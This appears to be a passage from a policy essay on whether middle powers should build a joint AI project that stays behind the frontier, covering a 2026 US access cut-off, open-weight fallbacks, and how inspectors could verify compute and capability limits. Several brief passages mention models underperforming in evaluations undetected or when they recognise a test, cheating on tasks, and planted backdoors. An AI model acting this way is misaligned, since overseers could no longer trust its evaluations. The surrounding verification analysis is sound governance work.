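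The EU said the order showed Europe's need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's leader pointed to the risk of relying on a few American firms (Semafor, *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). But most allies asked for access that week. At the G7 summit in Évian, which began three days after the order, delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models (The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

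Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed more gently to "mutual interest", as quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

None of this produced an agreement. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin found no binding outcome (*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Stan writes that the British government lobbied on its own for an exemption and that Washington gave it "zero chance" (*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, 2026). Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman denied any such request, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian site vc.ru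 (*Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*, 2026).

On 26 June, the US government allowed a select group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. By then OpenAI, at the administration's request, was also limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved.

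### Between full access and none

Access after June fell somewhere between Leicht's two futures. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But at about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

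The first users of Mythos 5.1 were all vetted American organisations, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for this. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The summary adds that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to new models would mean.

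*Against Comparative Advantage* treats access as a matter of degree. A supplier can give some customers slower answers or let them process less text. Companies that vet their users for safety reasons can distinguish between customers more finely, and governments can use better access as a reward. On a trip to Japan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told the Japanese government that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos.

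In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends combining "sovereign sub-frontier capabilities" with import deals from several suppliers. He advises countries to make sure they can switch suppliers if prices rise, and to spread their contracts and have some data centres of their own in case suppliers ration computing power. He also suggests that they keep a fast-follower somewhere among their close allies in case the United States cuts them off completely, with Mistral as a possible joint fallback for Europe.

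That does not quite contradict *The Moonshot*, in which Leicht accepts that followers are useful where the frontier doesn't matter and that they weaken American leverage a little. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy but would not build a large consolidated project to get one. He regards the fallback as insurance, so its price matters a great deal.

A joint project that stayed behind the frontier would have helped very little in a cut-off as narrow as the one in June. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. A project with a six-month lag could have matched only the frontier of December 2025, and Opus 4.8 was probably better than that, so ministries and hospitals would have switched to Opus 4.8 rather than the project's model. The organisations that lost access to Mythos had no close substitute, and the project could not have given them one.

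A fallback becomes much more valuable if the United States withdraws all its models at once. If one total cut-off lasted 18 days every year, a project costing €11 billion a year, the middle of the range in the European proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, would have to save its members about €610 million a day to pay for itself through those days alone. That is about 1% of daily output for a coalition that produces €20 trillion a year. A coalition whose firms and ministries relied heavily on AI could plausibly lose that much. But the project's benefit is only what it saves compared with the next-best fallback, a model that anyone can download.

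### What anyone can download

Members could run an open-weight model on their own machines, and no foreign government could switch it off. A country can store weights for as long as it likes, so Leicht's claim that nobody can stockpile AI capability is true of the computing power needed to run models but not of the weights.

These models are also quite close to the frontier. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at only three months in certain capabilities and more than six months overall. Epoch's newer estimate for general ability is about four months. AISI puts the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

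If a joint project lags too far behind the frontier, its general-purpose model will therefore be worse than a free one. In early September 2026, a project with a twelve-month lag would have had to stay about half a year of progress below Kimi K3, while one with a six-month lag could have roughly matched it. This is awkward for supporters of a follower rule, because the race models suggest a year's lag would reassure the leaders, but members would get more from a lag of a few months.

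The members would also have to decide whether their rule covers models they download. If the project downloaded Kimi K3 and trained it further on hospital records, it might produce a model above the project's limit without advancing AI capabilities in general. If the rule forbade this, the members would be worse off than countries outside the project. If the rule allowed it, they would have little reason to train a general-purpose model of their own.

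One benefit of training their own model is that middle powers would have an assured supply if open releases stopped. *Against Comparative Advantage* lists some early signs that they might. Alibaba released the latest two models in its popular Qwen series without publishing their weights. Meta kept Muse Spark closed partly because the model had triggered internal safety thresholds.

If no developer had released a better open model after Kimi K3, a project with a twelve-month lag could have overtaken it from 5 March 2027, less than eight months after K3's release. But the members would have needed the chips and staff by then. A government that started building only after open releases stopped would face a gap of years.

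They would also get a model they could trust, because they would know what data went into it and who had trained it. A developer can plant a backdoor that makes a model do something harmful when it receives a particular signal and behave normally the rest of the time. Researchers cannot yet reliably rule this out by inspecting the weights. Middle powers would worry most about using Chinese models in defence and other sensitive work. American companies publish weights too, but *Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that they will hold back open models that would compete with their products. Google's open Gemma 4, for example, is weaker than its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

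### How close each use has to be

How much a lag matters depends on what the model is for. In some uses, the model's value depends only on its own capability, P, while in others it depends on P − A, where A is the capability of an opponent's model. The opponent may not have a frontier model, so A can be well below the frontier's capability, F. Neither Leicht nor Abecassis and colleagues measure how much capability each use requires, and the evidence for most of these uses is thin.

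Most public-service work needs only adequate AI performance. If a tax office could usefully draft letters with GPT-5 in September 2025, it could do the same with an equally good model a year later, however far the frontier had advanced. Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens can't opt out of public services the way firms can change suppliers, so a state that depends on foreign AI for these services is especially vulnerable. They want reliable AI access for public services, which a project that stays behind the frontier could provide.

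Governments also deal with people who have better AI than they do. Leicht expects so many AI-assisted regulatory filings, legal challenges and pieces of synthetic media that they might overwhelm an administration without comparable AI. A competition authority with weaker models would be at a disadvantage when investigating a company that uses frontier models. It would need to import the best model available, or at least the one the company was using.

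The case for a limited project is strongest for sensitive government data, where control matters more than the last few months of progress. Leicht accepts that a country could train its own follower model on privileged data without showing anyone else how. Intelligence agencies could then use the model on material they would never send to a foreign company. They might instead run an American model in a secure national data centre, as Leicht also suggests, but its developer would still control the updates. An open-weight model would be enough if the agencies trusted its origin and the licence allowed the use.

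Being second would hurt scientists less than it hurts companies, because scientists usually publish their discoveries. They may not get to use the best models anyway. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Fable 5 passes certain biology questions to the older Opus 4.8 instead of answering them. OpenAI vets the users of GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences system. A joint project could give approved biologists in its member states a model that refuses fewer questions and is trained on the members' pooled data.

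But the members' own limit might restrict this work. A ceiling on biological capability would cover some of it, and a rule to stay behind the frontier in every field would stop the project from leading in the field where pooled data gave it an advantage. Climate science or materials research would probably be an easier place to start.

Cyber defenders have to keep up with attackers, who don't need frontier models. Leicht expects attackers to use stolen models, models whose safeguards they have bypassed, and open models close to the frontier. If attackers can download a model that is four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, a defender whose model is twelve months behind is worse equipped than they are. A defender six months behind would be about equally equipped.

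Defenders want better models than attackers have, because they need to find and fix a flaw before somebody uses it. The organisations scanning their systems with Mythos had a head start of several months over anyone with an open model. A project that stayed behind the frontier would not give its members that head start, so they would still need imported tools. If the imports stopped, a project close behind the frontier could find at least some of the flaws that attackers with open models were about to find. A project capped at OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity would help even less.

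A model behind the frontier is good enough for many problems in safety research. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so researchers could use an older model to study the weakness that led to the June order. With their own model, they could examine the weights and rerun parts of the training without permission. They can also examine an open model's weights, but its developer often keeps the training data and methods secret.

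Other problems may appear only in stronger systems. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform in evaluations without being detected may be one of them, and a defence that works on a weaker model might fail on Astra. AISI also could not have judged the dangers of Mythos 5.1 by testing a European model from the year before. Governments need access to frontier models for that work.

A joint model could get its members a lower price for American models, even if they never used it. Suppose a country values a year's access to the best American model at 100 and the best open model at 70. If running costs are negligible and the buyer and seller split the extra value of 30 equally, as economists often assume, the country pays 15 and keeps 85. With a joint model worth 80 as its fallback, it would pay 10 and keep 90. A joint model worth 65 would not lower the price, because the country can already use the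 better open model for free.

A follower could help its members negotiate better terms for imported AI, which might be worth a lot across every user in ten countries. This answers Leicht's claim that a follower is unnecessary when imports are available. But it works only when the other side is bargaining. An American official who offers Mythos to Japanese banks may have to offer more if Japan has an alternative. The June order, by contrast, came from a security concern in Washington, and Leicht argues that the administration had not seriously considered its effects on allies. A fallback would not have changed that decision.

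### What each level of ambition buys

Staying behind saves a lot of money on training. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $2.8 billion in 2027. A project one year behind would only need to match the 2027 model in 2028, and better algorithms should by then have reduced the compute required. If they cut it by a factor of three to six, as two estimates discussed earlier suggest, the project's final run would cost about $0.5–0.9 billion, or 7–14% of the cost of the leading run that year.

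The total saving would be smaller, because experiments and staff also cost money and the project would need many chips to serve its users. If frontier runs keep getting more expensive, the follower's runs will too. Leicht notes that followers would then spend more and more money while the leaders took most of the revenue.

| Option | Rough cost | If American models stay available | If Washington withdraws them all |
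|---|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight models | Chips and electricity only | Good enough for routine work | Members keep the copies they have but may get no new ones |
| Support an existing follower such as Mistral | Depends on the contracts | Some choice of supplier | A trusted fallback, at whatever level the company has reached |
| Joint project below the frontier | €10–12 billion a year in the European plan, which does not price a permanent follower | Private data, research and bargaining weight | A trusted fallback that members control |
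| Joint frontier project | About $125 billion a year by Leicht's estimate | A competitor to American companies | A full replacement, if it succeeds |

Supporting an existing company is the strongest alternative to a limited joint project. Semafor reported in June that Mistral was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion. At that valuation, the whole company would cost less than the first three years of the European institution, and governments wouldn't have to buy it. They could sign long contracts for a model that met their security requirements. But a company with private investors could hardly promise to stay behind the frontier for good, so members who wanted the self-limit for its own sake would still need something they controlled.

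Supporters of a deployment-first approach would spend the money on using AI instead. Leicht favours this whenever access is open, and the Bennett School's argument that countries are not in a zero-sum race also supports it. A programme that helps hospitals and factories adopt AI can use whichever model is best at the time, and it keeps most of its value if one supplier fails. Von der Leyen told the G7 that the EU was becoming a leading market for industrial AI, and it would be odd to neglect that strength in order to train another model.

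Adoption makes a cut-off more painful because more of the economy then runs on imported models. One relatively cheap precaution, which Leicht recommends, is for countries to build or buy the software that connects a model to its users separately from the model, so they can switch models. After the June order, The National Law Review advised companies to check which of their internal tools called the suspended models and to consider rerouting them. An organisation that needed weeks to reroute its tools would have got little from even an excellent fallback model during an 18-day suspension.

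*Against Comparative Advantage* makes a more hopeful case for building, based on South Korean steel. In 1969, the World Bank judged that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The country built the industry anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling its steelmaker, POSCO, the most efficient in the world. Countries can create an advantage by investing in an industry, and this might be true of AI too. But POSCO was free to overtake its rivals, whereas a project that had to stay behind the frontier permanently would pay to enter the industry and give up the chance to lead it.

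The post proposes state-backed national laboratories rather than a frontier project. They would improve on the best open models while governments kept buying American models. The laboratories would start separately, because sharing costs and benefits between countries is difficult, and could merge later.

Leicht warns that any such effort may fail very slowly. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into a "frontier AI initiative" will hear that it is going well, wait another year, and put off the import deals they need. An openly declared self-limit would reduce this risk, because ministers would know from the start that the project was no substitute for frontier models and that they still had to negotiate access to American ones.

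## How others could check that the limit is kept

A limited project can reassure those leading in AI only if they believe it is keeping to its limit, so its members need to produce evidence that outsiders can test.

### Who has to be convinced

Each member will worry that a partner might take the project's methods home and build something more capable alone. Members have a good view of the project itself, because their officials sit on its board and their researchers work at its sites, but they would lack a similar view of each other's national AI programmes.

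Washington and Beijing would want to know whether the project is within its limit today, and how quickly it could exceed it if the members changed their minds. The United States starts with more information, since American firms sell the members most of their chips. China would have to get most of its evidence from the project, and it might suspect American allies of showing Washington more. It would probably insist on a neutral inspectorate or its own inspectors.

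Most voters in the member countries won't read training logs, so they would need an independent body to publish a few facts each year, such as how much compute the project used for training, how its best model scored, and whether inspectors found a breach.

Nobody can offer these groups certainty, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They imagine inspectors who can see 80% of a country's AI chips perfectly and the rest not at all. They write that whether this is good enough depends on the political reasons for the agreement. For a compute cap, the unseen 20% could matter a great deal.

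### What a cluster can do in a month

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use about 40% of that speed. If N such chips run for t seconds, then

total FLOP = N × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × t

| H100-class chips | FLOP per day | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 20,000 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 14 days | 145 days |
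| 7,900 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 37 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²² | 289 days | 8 years |

Members that promised to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP could make a violation very slow by owning only a few thousand chips, but those would be too few to serve all their users. A project with 100,000 chips could break its promise within a month. Inspectors of a large shared cluster therefore have to check what the chips are doing, not just how many there are.

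Inspectors also have to check often. An inspector who came every three months could arrive two months after the project had passed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The project could exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. If inspectors could not see 20,000 of the 100,000 chips, as in the example from Harack and colleagues, those chips alone could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months.

### Accounting for every calculation

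In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit outlined a way to check that such a limit is kept. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. An inspector would check that snapshots from randomly chosen chips matched a recorded run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble an unregistered cluster.

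Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, develop this into a fuller system of compute accounting. Their RAND working paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts but has not gone through formal peer review, separates two problems. Inspectors must show that the declared uses of the chips are true and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. For a joint project, the work would have four steps:

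1. **Declare the chips.** The project lists the AI chips it owns or rents and where they are. Inspectors visit a random sample, and cameras can watch the rest between visits.
2. **Measure their use.** Power meters and other sensors show how hard the chips are working. From this, inspectors estimate how many calculations the cluster performed.
3. **Keep training records.** Before a run, the project files a training plan with the data, the algorithm, the settings and the starting weights. During the run, it saves intermediate versions of the model. Harack and colleagues call the full record a training transcript.
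4. **Make spot checks.** Inspectors repeat random segments of the run on chips they trust. If they start from one saved version and follow the plan, they should arrive at something very close to the next one.

The inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with the measured total. In a year, 100,000 chips at 40% use perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose the project declares 9 × 10²⁶ for serving users, 2.5 × 10²⁶ for experiments and 5 × 10²⁵ for training runs. That leaves 6 × 10²⁵, or about 5% of the total, unexplained. The gap might be measurement error, but it could also hide six runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, though not one of 10²⁶.

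A lower cap thus requires more precise measurement. A hidden run of 10²⁶ would use about 8% of this cluster's annual capacity, while a run of 10²⁵ would use less than 1%. Baker and colleagues warn that outside sensors give imprecise readings and are best suited to agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. If the members lowered their cap every year to keep up with better algorithms, they would also need more precise instruments every year.

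Inspectors can look for hidden training runs by picking chip-hours at random and asking for the matching records. If a hidden run uses 8% of the cluster's chip-hours, 50 checks have a less than 2% chance (0.92⁵⁰) of missing it completely. If the run uses only 1%, that chance is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰), and inspectors would need about 300 checks to bring it below 5%. These figures optimistically assume that the project cannot fake a record. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might be able to produce records of training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

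A dishonest project could also report real work but exaggerate how long it took. If its managers claimed that its chips ran at 30% of their top speed when they really ran at 40%, a quarter of the calculations would go unreported. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, and physical signals that don't match that work. They also observe that a dishonest project will cheat at the step where discovery is least likely, so excellent power meters are of little use if nobody has checked the list of chips.

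These checks would require the project to hand over its most valuable secrets, including its weights and training code. To protect them, Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and run the machines, while the project controls the building and everything that leaves it. Only a verdict comes out, even though the cluster takes in large amounts of data. Harack and colleagues would let a human assessor send out a single yes or no for each judgement, and perhaps ban that person from working for a government or leading AI company for some years. As milder precedents, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code on controlled premises.

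### Which parts exist

Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because international institutions usually give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the shared resources. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but expect five years of serious effort to change this.

A self-limited joint project is an agreement of both kinds. Its members could already check that the project was spending their money and chips as agreed. Convincing Washington and Beijing that it had not trained a forbidden model is closer to the harder problem. But the rating is deliberately pessimistic. For example, it assumes that the rules must also cover secret military systems, which a civilian project could exclude.

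In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware methods from deployable to speculative and finds that the methods most needed for an international treaty are the least mature. The next table combines his ratings with the findings of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records from cloud providers | In use | Each provider sees only its own chips |
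| Power metering | In use for rough estimates | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that recognises AI training from chip activity | 95% accurate with cooperative users | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could start now | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Repeating segments of a training run | Research | Developers might forge the records |
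| Devices that record traffic between chips | Research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chips | Research, with no working prototypes | Years from widespread use |

H100s already count their own calculations, but the counters exist for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If the work had started in October 2026, secure counters would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. A joint project could install the new chips in its own data centres sooner, but it would still have to wait for chip companies to make them.

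Confidential computing is further along. It lets two parties run a program on their combined data without seeing each other's. Several companies have built it into AI chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic in a pilot for confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could break existing versions. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its rival AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology.

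Work published in 2026 fills some of the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, proposes recording a cluster's data traffic as raw evidence of what its chips did. Inspectors would still need other methods to interpret the evidence, and the paper does not cover undeclared chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, also researches verification. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers includes a study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari on detecting hidden training from telemetry, the readings that machines report about their own activity.

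Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures. A joint project that gave inspectors access to a registry of its chips, independent power meters and randomly chosen training segments would be easier to check than any leading company is under those rules. Inspectors with these tools would have a fair chance of noticing if a tenth of the cluster were missing from the accounts, but a much smaller chance if only 1% were missing.

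### What tests of a model can show

Compute records are enough to enforce a compute cap, but checking a rule to stay behind the frontier or a ceiling on dangerous skills requires testing what the finished model can do. A test score reflects only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during a test certainly has that skill, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right approach.

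Testing is better at proving that a project has broken its promise than that it has kept it. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, in which rewording the instructions can change a model's score considerably. They quote the AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Measurements of a model's capability can be very uncertain. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at between 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR also considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours, which covers most of that range.

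The longest time-horizon reading is about 24 times the shortest. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, that difference would be about 23 index points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. If members had promised to stay a year behind the frontier and measured themselves by time horizon, whether they had kept the promise could have depended on how cheating was scored. They should agree on such scoring rules in advance.

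Models may also underperform when they recognise a test. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification mechanisms adds that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

Inspectors must also check that they are testing the right model, because a project could present a weaker version and keep the strong one on another machine. MIRI suggests using a secure environment on the chips to confirm that the weights and code under test match those in training or in use, but doubts that current chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

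How often models are tested also affects how wide the safety margin must be. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that the technical teams of a US government project report at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a listed capability. When she wrote, OpenAI's framework called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in the equation used earlier for compute caps, a model gains about 2.6 times as much capability between tests under the sixfold rule as under the doubling rule, so the sixfold rule would need a wider margin.

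Inspectors can learn more from tests and training records together than from either alone. Tests show the least that a model can do. Records of the compute, data and algorithms used to train it show which higher levels of ability are unlikely. A low score would be fairly believable for a model trained openly with 10²⁵ FLOP and only published methods. The same score from a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would suggest that the testers had missed something or that the project was hiding another version.

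### A ceiling needs less evidence than a follower rule

To enforce a capability limit, inspectors need access only to the project, not the cooperation of any American or Chinese company. They set the tests, examine the project's models and compare the results with the limit.

Under a follower rule, checkers also need to know how capable frontier models were on the date used to set the project's limit. If the rule counts unreleased models, other developers hold that information and have reasons to misreport it. A company could understate its progress to hold the project back, or overstate it to impress investors, which would loosen the project's limit.

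The second measurement also adds error. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 was about 2.5 points on either side of its score. If the scores for the project's model and the frontier model had independent errors of that size, the gap between them would have an error of about 3.5 points, or three months of progress. A six-month lag could then look like three months or nine. However, a follower rule is easier to test in one respect. If a set of tests underrates every model by a similar amount, the errors partly cancel when inspectors compare two models, but not when they check one model against a ceiling.

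A long lag makes the information about the leaders less sensitive. Under a twelve-month rule, inspectors need to know where the frontier was a year ago, and a company may be more willing to disclose a year-old result than a current one. It wouldn't have to publish the score. An evaluator who knew both the company's score and the project's could report only whether the project was below its limit, much like the single yes or no that Harack and colleagues describe.

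Evaluators with that kind of access may soon exist. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same. But these are voluntary promises by two American companies. The evaluators might not be allowed to share results with a foreign project, and they would know nothing about unreleased Chinese models. For now, a follower rule is easier to verify if it counts only public models, but members will then have to accept being further behind the real frontier than they promised.

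### Why a joint project is easier to inspect than a rival state

A government that wanted to train a forbidden model secretly at home could pick loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked, but the managers of a joint project would have to keep the secret among engineers from perhaps ten countries, each with a government that could protect an informant. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. On that basis, a large training run by a mixed team would be about the hardest kind to hide. Members could strengthen this check by staffing each sensitive team from several countries and paying for whistleblowers' legal protection.

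Shared data centres also help with verification. Harack and colleagues describe sites that both the developer and the inspectors have verified, where inspectors check a training plan before the run can start. In a related scheme they call "greenlighting", the chips stay locked until the plan passes the check. Members of a joint project have their own reason to want such controls, since none would want the host country to use the cluster secretly, and the same lock could also reassure outsiders.

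Existing developers would have to replace their chips to make them more secure, which a new project can avoid. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. A project that hasn't bought its chips yet can require security and access for inspectors in the purchase contracts, and can record each chip from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when authorities track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

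The project could admit embedded evaluators from its first day and give them a broader role than those at the companies may have. They could read training plans, test intermediate versions of a model and follow the compute accounts continuously. To keep them independent, the members could pay them from a separate fund and bar project managers from choosing them. There is a precedent in the Western European Union, under which European allies accepted inspections of one another's arms.

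Giving Washington and Beijing the same access would be much harder. Many members would see a Chinese evaluator inside the project as a spy, and some would see an American one the same way. The trusted cluster could let both countries run tests without taking the weights, but the members would first have to build it and persuade both governments to rely on it. Alternatively, a neutral team could do the daily work and share only its conclusions. That would better protect the project's secrets, though Beijing in particular might not put much trust in the conclusions.

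### What would stay hidden

A member could break the spirit of the promise at home even if the project's accounts were perfect. A country needs only 7,900 H100-class chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Japan's planned Noetra cluster would have about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and even if these were no faster than H100s, it could perform that much computation in three and a half months. Nothing suggests that Japan intends this, but a limit that covers only the joint project would not prevent it.

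Outsiders would struggle to find a secret national programme. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 7,900 H100s would fall below that threshold, and a government could divide the chips between several buildings. Purchase records help more but are also incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only about 15%.

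The members would therefore have to declare their large national clusters as well as the project's. Baker and colleagues warn that a country could cheat by combining a small undeclared cluster with a small undeclared use of a declared one, so they suggest setting each threshold at half the amount that matters. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, members would then declare every cluster above about 4,000 H100-class chips. If algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year, a country could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run a year later with 1,300–2,600 chips, so the threshold would soon have to fall.

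Governments can also rent chips abroad. Cloud providers could report large customers, but Ansari points out that a customer can divide the work between several providers. MIRI raises a similar problem for its proposed treaty, whose members might secretly move research to countries outside it. Its proposed safeguards include embedded auditors, interviews with researchers, asylum for whistleblowers and inspections within 24 hours when there is credible cause for concern. Middle powers could agree to some of these measures among themselves, but they could not inspect a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

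Compute accounting does not detect leaked methods. A researcher who returns to a national laboratory after two years at the project can bring a better training technique with her. If it made training three times more efficient, the home country would need about 2,600 chips instead of 7,900 to match the same model in a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that limits on compute will not last if algorithms can improve freely. It covers more than 20 ways of checking restrictions on research, from search warrants to automated reviews of training code, and MIRI's summary names whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce. But a joint project exists partly to train its members' researchers, so it can hardly forbid them to use what they have learned.

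Members could also change a model after the project hands it over. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for months, but further training with 10²³ FLOP would take 1,000 H100-class chips only about three days. That training might restore a dangerous skill that the project had tried to leave out. The project could prevent this by keeping the weights at the shared sites and letting members use the model remotely. If it trusted the chips' security, it could also send out encrypted copies that work only on approved machines. Both arrangements would weaken the members' independence, because a ministry could lose the model if the project or its host country withdrew access. If the project published its weights, inspectors would not know whose data centre to visit.

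## What pushes members to drop the limit

Inspectors can at most establish that the project is keeping to its limit now. Whether it still does in five years depends on what the members want then, and they will probably be under more pressure to exceed it than when they signed.

### Why the promise becomes more expensive

To see when the limit starts to cost the members something, let B(t) be the best model the project could build at time t with its chips, staff and money, and K(t) the most capable model its rule allows. Then

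capability given up = max{0, B(t) − K(t)}

At first B is far below K, so the promise doesn't hold the project back. Suppose that in September 2026 the project could have built a model that scored 137 points on Epoch's index, 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Suppose also that the frontier then advances 14 points a year and that the project could advance 20 by spending heavily.

| Years after September 2026 | Frontier | Best model the project could build | Given up under a twelve-month lag | Given up under a ceiling at 180 |
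|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 137 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 195 | 177 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 209 | 197 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 223 | 217 | 8 | 37 |
| 5 | 237 | 237 | 14 | 57 |

The members give up nothing for the first two years under either rule. Many parliaments sit for four or five years, so some of the ministers who signed would have left office by the time members had to give something up, and their successors would have to defend the promise.

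After that, members under the lag rule never give up more than a year of progress unless the project could overtake the leaders, while under the ceiling they give up more and more for as long as the project could have advanced. On these numbers, this makes the ceiling much harder to keep than the lag rule, although it is easier to verify.

Members face the most pressure to drop the limit when their project is succeeding, because it could then exceed the limit. If Leicht is right that followers fall further behind as AI improves, the project will stay below the limit anyway, and its members would gain nothing by dropping it.

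### Who would press for more

Defence ministries would probably be the first to object to the limit, because they compare a model with what an opponent has. A ministry that could not get the latest American model while the project stayed behind the frontier might ask for an exemption for classified work. Outsiders would find work done under that exemption harder to check than anything else the project did.

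Treasuries would want their money back. Leicht compares his frontier project to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments supported through its early years. The public would take the early risk and own the laboratory, and governments could later sell part of it. He notes that frontier laboratories tend to be valuable. One that had promised never to lead would presumably sell for less, so a government short of money would have a reason to drop the promise.

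National AI companies could push to drop the limit or to keep it. A company that builds its products on the joint model would want a better model. A company that competes with the project might welcome the limit, since it holds back a subsidised rival but doesn't apply to the company itself. Its government might then defend the limit for the company's sake, which is the conflict of interest Brundage warned about.

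Researchers who object to the limit can leave. Leicht expects former employees of the American laboratories to bring techniques with them, but he warns that this could stop as those laboratories share less information internally. A project that lost its best people over the limit might not be able to replace them later, so its managers would have a strong reason to side with the researchers who object.

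Voters might not think about the limit until a cut-off like that of Fable 5 affected them. An opposition party could then ask why the government had paid for AI and forbidden itself to improve it, and ministers might have only days to answer.

The United States could also divide the members. Leicht expects it to approach them one at a time, and asks whether Britain, for instance, would refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. A member that accepted such an offer might leave the project. If it stayed, it would lose little by keeping the limit, because it could use American models, while members without an offer would lose much more.

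### How one doubt becomes several

A member may also want to drop the limit because it suspects that a partner already has. Take a project with ten members, each of which thinks there is a 5% chance that any particular partner is secretly going past the limit at home. If the partners act independently, the chance that at least one of the other nine is doing so is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

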